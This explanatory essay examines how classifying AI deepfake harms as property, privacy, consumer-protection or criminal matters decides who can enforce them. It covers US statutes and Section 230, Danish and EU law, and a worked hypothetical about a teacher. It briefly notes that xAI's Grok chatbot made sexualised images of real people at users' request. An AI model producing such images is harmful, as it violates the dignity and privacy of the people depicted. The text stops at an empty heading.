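# How the legal category of an AI harm determines who enforces it

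## What a legal category decides

No single branch of law covers the harms people do with artificial intelligence. When someone clones a singer's voice or makes a fake nude of a real person, anyone who wants to respond has to fit the facts into an existing branch of law or a new statute modeled on one. Four branches are used most. Property law treats a face, voice or photograph as something that belongs to somebody. Privacy law protects a person's control over their life and image, consumer protection law governs how businesses treat the public, and criminal law covers conduct the state punishes. A harm's legal category is the branch under which someone pleads it, and the same facts often fit several.

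In a now ordinary case, an unknown user finds a teacher's staff photo, which a colleague took, on her school's website. The user has an image generator put her face on a nude body and posts the result on a large social media platform. The body is not hers, the user has probably made no money, and nobody at the platform knew of the picture until someone complained. The picture is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a sexual or nude image of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, that someone shares without that person's consent.

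The category settles who holds the claim, who may bring it, what that party has to prove, what the platform has to do, and what remedy follows. For the teacher, in the United States, the answers run roughly like this:

| Category | Who holds the claim | Who may bring it | What they must prove | What the platform must do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property (copyright) | The colleague, or the school | The copyright holder | Ownership of the photo, and copying | Remove the image after a valid notice, or lose legal protection | Damages, sometimes a fixed sum; a court order |
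| Property (right of publicity) | The teacher | The teacher | Use of her likeness, usually for gain | Depends on the court | Damages; a court order |
| Privacy | The teacher | The teacher | Varies by state; typically that she is identifiable and did not consent | Usually nothing, because of federal immunity | Damages; a court order |
| Consumer protection | The public | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general | An unfair or deceptive practice by a business | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalties; orders against the business |
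| Crime | The state | A prosecutor | That the user knowingly published the image, beyond reasonable doubt | Usually nothing | Prison or a fine for the user |

The copyright row is unlike the others. Copyright in a photograph ordinarily belongs to whoever took it, or to their employer if taking it was part of the job, so the teacher may have to ask her colleague to act for her. The colleague would not have to prove anything about nudity or consent. If the generator had made a new image of her face from many pictures, it might not have copied any single photograph closely enough to infringe.

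The 48-hour duty comes from the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal statute that spans two legal categories. People who post such images can face criminal penalties, while a platform that fails to remove an image and its duplicates in time faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm note Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC began enforcing the rules for platforms on May 19, 2026. The teacher can start the 48-hour period herself by sending the platform a request. If the platform doesn't act in time, she can report it to the FTC, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC then decides whether to pursue the platform, and any penalty goes to the government.

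### When lawsuits work and when regulators do

Enforcement is private or public depending on who decides whether to bring the case. In private enforcement, the injured person sues, alone or in a class, or an organisation sues for them. In public enforcement, a regulator, attorney general or prosecutor decides. A tort, the ordinary civil wrong, is enforced privately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts tort suits with criminal prosecutions on this point, and notes that the person suing must establish every element of the wrong. A claimant also needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring that particular claim.

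Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives the standard account of when lawsuits work better than regulation and when regulation works better. It compares the two on four points: what the private parties and the public authority each know about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and the administrative cost.

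A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the ability to pay and the chance of escape into a formula. Let x be what a party spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of harm, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm. Society does best when the party minimises x + p(x)h. A party who fears only a lawsuit minimises something smaller:

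x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

An injurer takes too little care unless the victim is certain to sue and the injurer owns enough to cover the harm.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the image does the teacher $200,000 of harm, the user owns $10,000, and she has a one in ten chance of finding and suing him. His expected liability for posting it is a tenth of $10,000, or $1,000. Courts could raise damages to make up for injurers who are never sued. "Liability for Accidents" (Shavell 2008) calculates that damages equal to the harm divided by the chance of being sued restore the right incentive, which here means $2 million. That changes nothing for a user with $10,000, but it could matter a great deal to a company able to pay. For injurers who cannot pay, the same article lists other responses, including safety regulation, criminal liability, and liability for a party with some control over the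 injurer. In the teacher's case, the obvious candidate for that party is the platform.

Differences in knowledge, by contrast, favor private lawsuits over regulation. The teacher knows at once that the picture is fake and that she never agreed to it, while an agency knows neither until she reports it. Regulators also tend to set one standard for everybody because they cannot see each party's circumstances. In Shavell's model, the best uniform standard suits the party of average risk, so it is too strict for low-risk parties and too lax for dangerous ones. A 48-hour deadline that applies to both a hobby forum and a global platform is one such standard. The Take It Down Act reduces the information problem, though, because the victim's own request triggers the deadline.

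Cost is a reason not to rely on a lawsuit in a case like hers. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends an average of a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. In the survey's example of a suit that should happen but doesn't, a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it entirely. The harm is smaller than the cost of suing, so no victim sues and nobody takes the precaution. Regulation also has running costs, which the public pays whether or not harm occurs.

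In Shavell's model, using regulation and liability together is generally best. Regulation alone does as well when the chance of suit or the injurer's assets are so low that the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing, and the anonymous user looks close to that case. The result is only a rough guide here, since Shavell was modelling accidents and the user meant to post the picture. The idea of taking "care" fits the platform, or the maker of the image generator, much better than it fits him.

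### Three ways to protect the same right

If the law gives the teacher, rather than the user, control over such an image, it must still decide how strongly to protect that control. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the holder accepts, as with the sale of a house. Under a liability rule, a person may take or destroy the thing by paying a value that a public body sets, as when a careless driver pays an amount set by a court for breaking someone's leg. Under a rule of inalienability, the law forbids the transfer even between a willing buyer and seller, as with the sale of a kidney.

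These rules do not match the four categories one to one, and Calabresi and Melamed stressed that most rights are mixed. A house is protected by a property rule against a neighbour and by a liability rule against a government that takes it for public use with compensation, while inalienability applies if the owner tries to sell it while drunk. Copyright is property law, but a court that awards only damages for an infringement is applying a liability rule. A judge in a privacy suit who orders the image taken down gives the teacher something close to property-rule protection.

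The difference matters because, if damages were the only remedy, anyone with enough money could make a nude of the teacher and pay for it. Calabresi and Melamed addressed a similar problem when they explained why the law does more than charge a robber the value of what he took. They argued that a court's valuation only approximates what the thing is worth to its owner, so a robber's willingness to pay that amount does not show that he values the thing more. For violations of bodily integrity, they would not presume to weigh the victim's harm against the attacker's benefit at all. The criminal law therefore adds a penalty beyond the value of the loss, which they called an "undefinable kicker", to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

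They also explained why the law treats a driver more gently than a thief. A driver cannot bargain in advance with a pedestrian he has not yet hit, whereas a thief knows what he will take and from whom. The user who picked out the teacher's photo is like the thief, because he knew whose face it was and could have asked. Full inalienability does not fit her case, because an adult may consent to an intimate image. It applies to sexual images of children, which nobody's consent can make lawful.

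### Why the category is decisive for American platforms

The legal category decides who acts and what they can win. Against a platform in the United States, it often also decides whether there is a case at all, because of Section 230, a 1996 federal provision under which a platform is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that favours keeping the provision intact, describes the immunity in a one-page summary as covering state civil and criminal law and federal civil law (EFF, 2019).

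Under the U.S. Code, Section 230's immunity does not apply to intellectual property law, certain laws on sex trafficking and on the privacy of electronic communications, state laws consistent with Section 230, or the enforcement of federal criminal law. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Section 230*, the criminal law exception removes the immunity in a federal prosecution, but most courts that have considered the point still bar civil claims based on violations of criminal laws.

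This filter blocks the teacher's state-law privacy claim against the platform, as well as a charge by a state prosecutor under the state's own intimate-image offence. Federal prosecutors face no immunity, but they would have to prove that the platform itself committed a federal crime, and the teacher cannot make them bring a case. The filter does not block the colleague's copyright claim. Courts have split on whether the teacher's right of publicity counts as intellectual property for this purpose. A lawyer therefore has a reason to plead the harm as a property violation, regardless of whether a face really is property.

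The immunity has two limits that apply whatever the legal category. It does not protect the user who made and posted the picture, who can still be pursued if identified. It also does not cover content that a company creates itself, which became important when Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, made sexualised images of real people at its users' request. The Take It Down Act, a later and more specific federal statute, instead places a duty directly on the platform.

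Other countries rely more on online-safety regulation, which does not fit easily into any of the four categories. The UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act make platforms manage the risk of illegal content and let regulators fine those that do not. A regulator under these laws examines the platform's systems for handling complaints like the teacher's, and can do so without settling who owns the photo or needing her to sue.

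### The case that money and will matter more

A statute gives an agency power, but some scholars would say that the legal category matters less than whether somebody pays for investigators and decides to use them. The best evidence comes from securities law, where researchers have argued for two decades about public and private enforcement. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) recounts an influential 2006 comparison of countries, which concluded that private liability rules helped capital markets develop and that public enforcement made a negligible difference.

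Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, reversed that result by using regulators' staffing and budgets as the measure of public enforcement instead. Measured this way, stronger public enforcement was associated with more developed markets. But a comparison of countries cannot rule out that rich markets pay for larger regulators. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, partly avoided this problem by following the US Securities and Exchange Commission from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. When its budget rose, it became more active and firms complied better.

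Political will is harder to measure, but the first weeks of enforcement of the Take It Down Act offer some evidence of it. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). The agency's chairman credited the First Lady's dedication in the announcement that enforcement had begun (FTC, 2026). A chairman with other priorities could have sent no letters under the same statute. The FTC chooses its own targets, and nothing in the Act compels it to pursue the teacher's report about a large social media platform.

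This is a serious objection, but the securities evidence applies only in part. Listed companies have known addresses and file reports, while the user who targeted the teacher has no known address and files no reports. Money cannot make up for a power that the law withholds. Even the best-funded state prosecutor could not charge the platform under state law for the user's post, because Section 230 would block the case. The category also determines who pays for enforcement. The FTC pays under the platform provisions of the Take It Down Act, and the prosecutor's office pays in a criminal case. A privacy suit against the user depends on what the teacher can afford to pay a lawyer, or what a lawyer will risk on her behalf.

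## The case for treating it as property

Enforcement of property rights depends less on a public agency's budget or priorities than enforcement under the other categories. An owner can send a platform a demand, or sue, without first persuading an official to act. Performers, record companies and the Danish government make this independence central to their case for giving people property-style rights over their faces and voices. They also argue that everyone already understands ownership, and that ownership claims bind platforms where other claims often fail.

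Jakob Engel-Schmidt, Denmark's culture minister when the government announced its plan in 2025, said the government was sending "an unequivocal message" that people have a right to their own bodies, voices and faces, in remarks that Schirru quotes from The Guardian. The agreement between nine Danish parties, Kulturministeriet's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025), promised a clear legal basis that anyone could use to get realistic imitations taken off social media. According to Axelsson's *Owning the Self*, a law firm's note, the holder of the right could act without an agency by sending takedown notices, claiming compensation without showing harm to reputation, and holding a platform liable if it fails to act.

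In the United States the entertainment industry has led the campaign. In April 2024 Robert Kyncl, chief executive of Warner Music Group, asked a Senate subcommittee for an enforceable intellectual property right in likeness and voice, so that each person could license a copy or refuse one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' and broadcasters' union SAG-AFTRA, told the same hearing that while members were voting on a contract he had negotiated, someone circulated a deepfake in which he appeared to urge them to vote no. The union later gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the NO FAKES bill, a federal proposal on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a person's face, body or voice. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's sponsor, described voice and likeness as "what makes us us", according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary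 Committee* (2026).

### How a privacy right became property

American states already have a version of this right. The right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice, and it began as a claim about privacy. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), an insurer had printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, in a newspaper advertisement that presented him as a healthy man who had bought its insurance, though he had no policy with the company. The Georgia Supreme Court held that the advertisement invaded his privacy, becoming the first state high court to recognise a right to privacy. Pavesich was not famous, and he did not have to prove that his likeness had commercial value.

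Privacy had a drawback for businesses because only the person concerned could hold the right. The problem surfaced in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a dispute over baseball cards. Haelan had bought the exclusive right to use players' photographs, and its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player had only a right of privacy, which he could not transfer. If so, Haelan's contracts were merely the players' promises not to sue Haelan, and the company had nothing to enforce against Topps.

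Judge Jerome Frank, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, disagreed. He held that a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, in addition to his right of privacy. He can grant that right exclusively, and the buyer can enforce it against third parties. Frank did not think the label mattered much. He wrote that calling the right property only meant that courts would enforce "a claim which has pecuniary worth".

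Later cases widened the right. An Ohio television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's entire fifteen-second human cannonball act at a county fair and showed it on the news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the only right of publicity case the US Supreme Court has decided, five of the nine justices held that the First Amendment did not protect the station. They compared the right of publicity to patent and copyright, which encourage people to produce work by letting them earn from it.

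*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) is the closest earlier case to today's disputes over cloned voices. Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, and she declined. The agency had already licensed the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Midler could not rely on copyright because she did not own the song. A federal appeals court in California still held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was a wrong under state law.

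Four years later the same court, in *White v. Samsung Electronics* (1992), let Vanna White of the game show *Wheel of Fortune* sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown standing beside a letter board. The advertisement used neither her name nor her face. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting when the full court declined to rehear the case, objected that a right to stop anything that reminds people of a celebrity takes raw material away from everyone else.

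The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman thinks this development was a mistake. In *The Right of Publicity* (2018) she argues that courts were already letting people, including well-known people, recover for unauthorised use of their image as a violation of privacy. On her account, making the right separate and transferable mainly allowed someone else to own it. A manager or record company could end up holding the rights to a living person's identity, and a former spouse or creditor could ask for a share.

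Creditors have tried to take a debtor's right of publicity. A civil jury had found O. J. Simpson responsible for killing Ron Goldman, and in 2006 Goldman's father asked a California judge to transfer Simpson's right of publicity to him as payment of the judgment. The judge refused. Most people would probably want that result, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the right as ordinary property, since a creditor can take a debtor's house.

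### Tennessee's statute and the federal bill

Tennessee, home to much of the American music business, passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in 2024. A 1984 law already gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. The act added voice, which it defined to include simulations. It also made people liable for knowingly making a person's voice or likeness available to the public without authorisation, which removes the usual need to show an advertisement or a sale. Software makers are liable too if their product's primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf.

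The federal Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act would similarly create a nationwide intellectual property right in an individual's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Roll Call reports that the bill would prohibit distributing unauthorised deepfakes and offering products designed primarily to make them, and that it has a provision for record labels similar to Tennessee's. It exempts parody, news and documentaries, among other things. In the version senators introduced in 2025, the exemptions did not apply to replicas depicting sexually explicit conduct, so satire would not have been a defence for a fake nude.

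The bill relies on notice and takedown, under which a platform must remove material after a valid notice or face a penalty. An uploader who thinks a removal was a mistake could formally contest it with a counter-notice, which can lead to the material being restored. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to remove replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each unauthorised work.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objects that such a sum also gives platforms a reason to remove lawful material. The objection has some force because a platform that wrongly deletes a parody risks much less than one that wrongly leaves a replica up. A counter-notice helps only uploaders who know about it and are willing to use it. TikTok and YouTube support the bill anyway. Large companies may find one federal rule cheaper to follow than many state ones, although NetChoice says the bill does not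 create a uniform standard.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on June 18, 2026. McDermott calls the vote unanimous, though four senators from both parties raised concerns at the time, mostly about free speech. The committee also adopted an amendment limiting liability when a replica resembles a non-famous person by coincidence. In July the bill was moving to consideration by the full Senate, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* (Siler, 2026). It would then need to pass the House.

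Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the main advocates of the NO FAKES Act, has presented it as protection for "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists, in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). She has also been negotiating with the White House to include the act in a larger package that would override some state AI laws. That could speed its passage or tie it to a package that is much harder to pass.

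### Denmark's amendment

The Danish government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would create two new rights, and the central one is not a copyright. Section 73a would forbid anyone to make available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as appearance, voice or movements, without that person's consent. It would protect every natural person, including foreigners, until 50 years after the year of their death.

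Section 65a gives performers a separate right against realistic imitations of their performances. The draft treats a performance as a product and a face or voice as part of a person. The performers' right would cover a cloned voice reading an audiobook in the style of a known narrator, while the general right would cover a faked television interview with the same narrator speaking as a private individual.

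The Danish culture ministry proposed renaming the Copyright Act the "Copyright etc. Act", because the new rights are not copyrights and one of them is a right of personality. A European Parliament briefing, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* (Karttunen, 2026), likewise describes new personality rights introduced through copyright law. The ministry chose the Copyright Act because it already governs much of the material people use to make imitations.

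Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, called this the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A written question to the minister in October 2025, recorded in the Folketing's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), took up the criticism that copyright traditionally supports the sharing of creative work through licences and payment, while this law is meant to stop sharing.

The general right covers only "realistic" imitations, meaning those likely to be confused with a genuine depiction of the person, and this limit matters for intimate images. An imitation with discreet elf ears might still count, while one with neon green skin and pink eyes probably would not. The ministry's notes add that an imitation clearly labeled as digitally generated would not normally create enough confusion to fall under the ban. A person who posts a fake nude labeled "AI-generated" could therefore argue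 that section 73a does not apply, although the label does little to help the person depicted.

Satire, parody and criticism of power are exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers others' rights or essential interests. The Danish think tank Justitia worried that this limit could make the satire exemption unclear, particularly because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", according to a second question in the Folketing's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*. Zenia Stampe, the current culture minister, concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports. Someone had turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak.

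People who share a banned imitation would face no fine or prison sentence. The victim could claim compensation under ordinary Danish rules and would not have to prove intent. Kulturministeriet states that the main purpose is to trigger the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to act on notices of illegal content. If a platform ignores a notice, the Danish regulator or the European Commission can fine it. The Danish right therefore depends on public authorities more than its supporters' language suggests. It also applies only in Denmark, so a platform can block an imitation there and leave it visible elsewhere.

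The Digital Services Act covers anything that is illegal under a member state's law, whatever the branch of law. Under Denmark's Criminal Code, sharing sexual material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance already carries a fine or up to six months in prison. A Danish victim of a fake nude could therefore already send a platform a valid notice. The amendment adds a civil claim for her that doesn't require proof of intent or impropriety. It would make a larger difference to someone whose face is used in a fake political speech.

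The start date has slipped more than once. Kulturministeriet's July 2025 consultation letter gave March 31, 2026, and the later draft gave July 1, 2026. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) reports that Denmark notified the draft to the EU and that the European Commission issued comments on February 3, 2026. The July date passed without a law. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that Stampe introduced the bill in parliament on October 8, 2026, with the satire exemption and its limit intact. She hopes it can take effect at the New Year.

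### Why the label matters against American platforms

Section 230's exception for intellectual property can determine whether a person has a case against an American platform over the use of her likeness, and federal courts disagree about what the exception covers.

Perfect 10, the publisher of an adult magazine, sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites displaying stolen photographs of its models. Many of the models had assigned their rights of publicity to the magazine. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. The judges reasoned that state laws differ widely, and that including them would defeat Congress's aim of protecting internet services from a patchwork of rules. The publicity claim failed because the right of publicity is state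 law.

*Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television news presenter, found that a dating advertisement on Facebook used a photograph of her that a shop's security camera had taken without her knowledge. The appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held, two to one, that the exception includes state intellectual property law. It also held that Pennsylvania's publicity statute qualifies because it protects the commercial value a person has built up in their identity.

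Whether a claim is treated as property can determine whether it survives. In the New Hampshire case *Doe v. Friendfinder Network* (2008), an anonymous user had posted a sexual profile of a woman on an adult dating site, with a nude photograph that could have passed for her. The federal trial judge held that Section 230 barred her privacy claims, except the one that amounted to a right of publicity claim, even though all of them involved the same facts and defendant.

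The NO FAKES bill would settle the disagreement, because even under the *CCBill* reading a federal intellectual property right falls outside the immunity. The 2025 text also stated expressly that the new right counts as intellectual property under Section 230. Avoiding the immunity is the best practical reason for an American victim to prefer the property label, but it depends on the wording of Section 230, a 1996 statute that Congress could amend to exclude privacy claims from the immunity too.

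### A court rules on cloned voices

The first major American ruling on AI voice clones gave the property argument less support than its advocates might have hoped. The voice actors Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage alleged that employees of Lovo, a synthetic voice company, had hired them anonymously through the freelance site Fiverr and misled them about what the recordings were for. They said Lovo then cloned their voices and sold the clones under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

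In July 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan decided which of the actors' claims could proceed in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. The judge dismissed the copyright claim over the voice clones because copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, and a new recording that imitates them does not infringe it. The judge also dismissed the trademark-law claims and, as the actors had pleaded it, the claim that training on their recordings infringed copyright. Sage, one of the actors, kept a narrower copyright claim over Lovo's use of her actual recordings.

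The actors' claim to control their voices did survive, but under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. The legislature passed the original version in 1903, after the state's highest court refused to protect a young woman whose portrait a flour company had put on its posters. The statute, headed "Right of privacy", covers only use in advertising or trade, but that limit did not block a claim against a company selling voices. The claims under the state's consumer protection law and for breach of contract also went ahead. The ruling came before any trial, so the court decided which legal theories fit the actors' allegations, not whether the allegations were true.

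### What property law gives the teacher

The teacher whose staff photo ended up on a nude body has two possible property claims, both with gaps. The first is copyright in the photo. If the colleague who took it, not the school, owns the copyright, the colleague can assign it to her in a signed document, and she can then use copyright's quick takedown procedure herself. Danish law also gives the photographer the exclusive right in the image, but the photographer cannot publish a commissioned portrait without the consent of whoever commissioned it. In her case, that would probably be the school.

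Even if she owned the copyright in the portrait, it would cover the photographer's choices, such as angle, lighting and framing, but not her face. If the generator pasted the face from the photo onto a new body, the copying is clear. If it redrew her from scratch with a different expression and lighting, a defendant could argue that the image contains nothing the copyright protects.

Judges have also resisted using copyright to remedy other kinds of harm. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress received death threats after a director dubbed an insult to the Prophet Muhammad over her few seconds in a film. She claimed copyright in her performance to get the film off YouTube. The full appeals court in California ruled that she had none, and observed that copyright is not meant to protect people from threats or distress.

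Her second claim is the right of publicity. Pennsylvania's statute protects a name or likeness only if it has commercial value and someone uses it for a commercial purpose. Her claim probably meets neither requirement, so it would probably fail even in a court that follows *Hepp*. Many other states do not require fame, but they do require that the likeness be used in an advertisement, in a product or for some other gain, and the user who posted the image sought none. Tennessee is an exception because, under its ELVIS Act, it is enough that he knowingly made her likeness public without permission.

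Winning might not bring her much either. A court might award her the market price of a licence, which could be close to nothing because nobody was offering to buy one. That price has little to do with the damage a fake nude does to a teacher's working life. Legislators can solve this with statutory damages, a sum per violation set by law and owed without proof of loss. The 2025 text of NO FAKES set $5,000 per work for an individual who breaks the rule. Copyright law has long provided for statutory damages, which help explain why authors could obtain a $1.5 billion settlement from the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

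### Whether people would sign the right away

Owners can normally sell what they own, and people with little bargaining power tend to sell cheaply. During the 2023 Hollywood strike, SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of proposing to scan background actors for one day's pay and keep using the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied. The teacher could be in a similar position without noticing. Her employment contract might let the school use her image in any medium, or an app's terms of service might let the app's owner do the same.

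Supporters of a property right can reply that a legislature decides what owners may do with it. A ban on sale, which Calabresi and Melamed called inalienability, can apply to part of a right and leave the rest open to trade. The three texts restrict sale to very different degrees.

| | Transfer during life | Limits on licences | After death |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | Allowed outright | No time limit | Ten years, then for as long as commercial use continues |
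| NO FAKES (2025 text) | Not allowed | In writing, for specifically described uses, up to ten years for an adult and five for a minor | Ten years, renewable up to 70 |
| Danish draft (section 73a) | Consent, and the right to later use of an imitation, can pass by agreement | No collective licensing | 50 years |

Denmark's ban on collective licensing stops any organisation from licensing people's faces in bulk on behalf of a whole group. The ministry justified the ban by the close link between these characteristics and a person's personality. Rothman gives a similar reason for keeping the right with the person.

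Limits of this kind answer part of her criticism. Ten years is still a long time for an actor who signs at 20, and the record-label provisions in both American texts let a company take legal action over another person's voice. But the limits do not weaken a victim's claim, because she can still sue over a right that she cannot sell and, if the right is federal, Section 230 still does not block her. Under the 2025 text, a general clause in the teacher's contract would not authorise a digital replica, since a licence has to describe the intended uses. The ELVIS Act has no such requirement.

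## The case for treating it as an invasion of privacy

Supporters of privacy law think contracts like the teacher's show what is wrong with treating a likeness as property. They argue that a face is part of a person, so nobody should be able to buy it or take it for a debt. A fake nude wrongs the teacher because someone else decided how she would appear to the world, and it wrongs her just as much if her likeness is worth nothing to an advertiser. She also has the claim from the start, without needing fame or a colleague's copyright.

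### The argument from dignity

Warren and Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, made the classic case for this view in *The Right to Privacy* in 1890, when cameras had become fast enough to photograph people unawares and newspapers had turned gossip into a trade. They argued that courts already protected privacy but called it property. A court would stop a stranger from publishing a fact in a man's diary, even that he had not dined with his wife on a certain day. Copyright could not explain this result, because it protects the words but not the facts they state. Market value could not explain it either, because the writer wanted nobody to read the diary. They concluded that the principle was "not the principle of private property, but that of an inviolate personality".

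Courts had also relied on contract. In an 1888 English case, the judge stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a customer's portrait, partly because her agreement with him implied that he would not. That reasoning could not help someone photographed in secret by a stranger, so Warren and Brandeis wanted a tort claim against strangers, which is what the teacher needs against a user she has never met. They proposed damages, even for hurt feelings alone, and court orders in a limited class of cases. Under their proposal, people could not sue over a publication of genuine public interest or over facts they had already made public themselves.

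The American legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Sexual Privacy* (2019), extended the argument to hidden cameras, leaked nudes and deepfakes. She defines sexual privacy as the social norms that govern access to people's bodies and intimate lives. When strangers post a fake sex video of a woman, she writes, it can lead to "a single aspect of one's self eclipsing one's personhood". The video can also damage her career. After a former boyfriend sent stolen nude photographs of Annie Seifullah, a New York school principal, to the school superintendent and the *New York Post*, the city demoted her and then suspended her for a year without pay. Those photographs were real, but an employer reacting to publicity may treat fake ones the same way.

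Some feminist scholars object that laws against such images imply that women should be ashamed of their bodies. Citron replies that the law would protect a woman's choice about who sees her body. Others point out that courts once cited family privacy to excuse men who beat their wives, and Citron replies that those courts ignored the wife's own privacy. The worry that privacy could hide abuse hardly applies to the teacher's case, since removing a fake nude conceals nothing that anyone did to her.

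Continental European countries protect face, voice and reputation through personality rights, which courts ground in human dignity. In *Copyright or personality rights?*, Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) use that tradition to criticise Denmark's copyright amendment. They argue that copyright rewards people for creating things, and nobody creates their own face in that sense. They fear that putting faces into copyright law will turn deepfakes into a licensing opportunity. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) likewise warns that the change could make voice and image transferable. The criticism applies more to the amendment's copyright label than to its text, which limits licensing but does not rule out every transfer.

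Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro prefer Spain's Organic Act 1/1982 as a model. Under that act, the rights to honour, privacy and one's own image are inalienable, and people can withdraw consent at any time, though they may have to compensate whoever relied on it. The act covers publishing someone's image by any process and doesn't require a commercial motive. Judges presume harm once the person proves the intrusion. Spanish actors and models still sell permission to use their image, but no record company or creditor can own the right itself.

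In Germany, the dubbing actor Manfred Lehmann won a case of this kind against a YouTube channel operator who had narrated videos with an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice. The Berlin Regional Court asked whether a substantial part of the audience would think Lehmann had authorised the videos, and held that how the operator had produced the voice did not matter. A fake nude clearly labelled "AI-generated" would be hard to challenge under that test.

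Judges weigh personality rights against freedom of expression by considering whether the publication contributes to a public debate, how prominent the person is, and how the publication affects her. A crude parody of a minister might survive that test, but a fake nude of a teacher contributes to no public debate.

### How European data protection works

Personality rights vary by country, and their holder usually has to go to court to enforce them. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies across the EU and adds a public regulator, the data protection authority. Suppose the teacher works in Spain and the platform has its European headquarters in Dublin.

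She must first show that the image is *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It need not include her name, because her pupils and colleagues would recognise her face. She then has to find a *controller*, meaning whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. Processing includes altering data and making it available, so the user processed her data when he made the image and again when he posted it. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but in *Lindqvist* (2003), a case about a Swedish church volunteer's web page, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption does not cover publishing on the open internet. A user who made the image on his own computer and kept it there would have a stronger case for the exemption.

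A controller needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that her own rights do not override. Data about someone's sex life gets stronger protection. Processing it is unlawful unless an exception applies, of which her explicit consent is the most obvious. The user has no plausible ground, and that gives her these remedies:

| Article | What it gives the teacher | Limits |
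|---|---|---|
| 17 | Erasure of the image without undue delay | The controller has a month to report what it has done, or up to three for complex requests; free expression can justify a refusal |
| 77 | A complaint to the authority where she lives or works, or where the infringement happened | The authority chooses what action to take |
| 78 | A court case against an authority that does not handle her complaint or gives her no news for three months | She must sue in that authority's country |
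| 79 | A suit against the controller in her own country | Somebody has to pay for it |
| 80 | A non-profit organisation to complain or sue for her | It can claim compensation for her only where national law allows |
| 82 | Compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress | She must prove damage; a controller escapes if it proves it was not responsible in any way |

The complaint and the lawsuit are independent, so she can pursue both. Article 80 also lets each country decide whether an organisation may act without a mandate from any victim, in which case the teacher would not have to come forward. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. By contrast, Spain's image-rights act presumes harm,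 so she would not have to prove it.

### Why the Irish regulator often leads

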